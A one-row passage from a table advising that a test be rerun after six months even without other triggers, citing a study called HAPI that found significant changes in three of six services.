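| Six months pass without any of these | Rerun the test anyway, since *HAPI* found significant changes within six months in three of six services |
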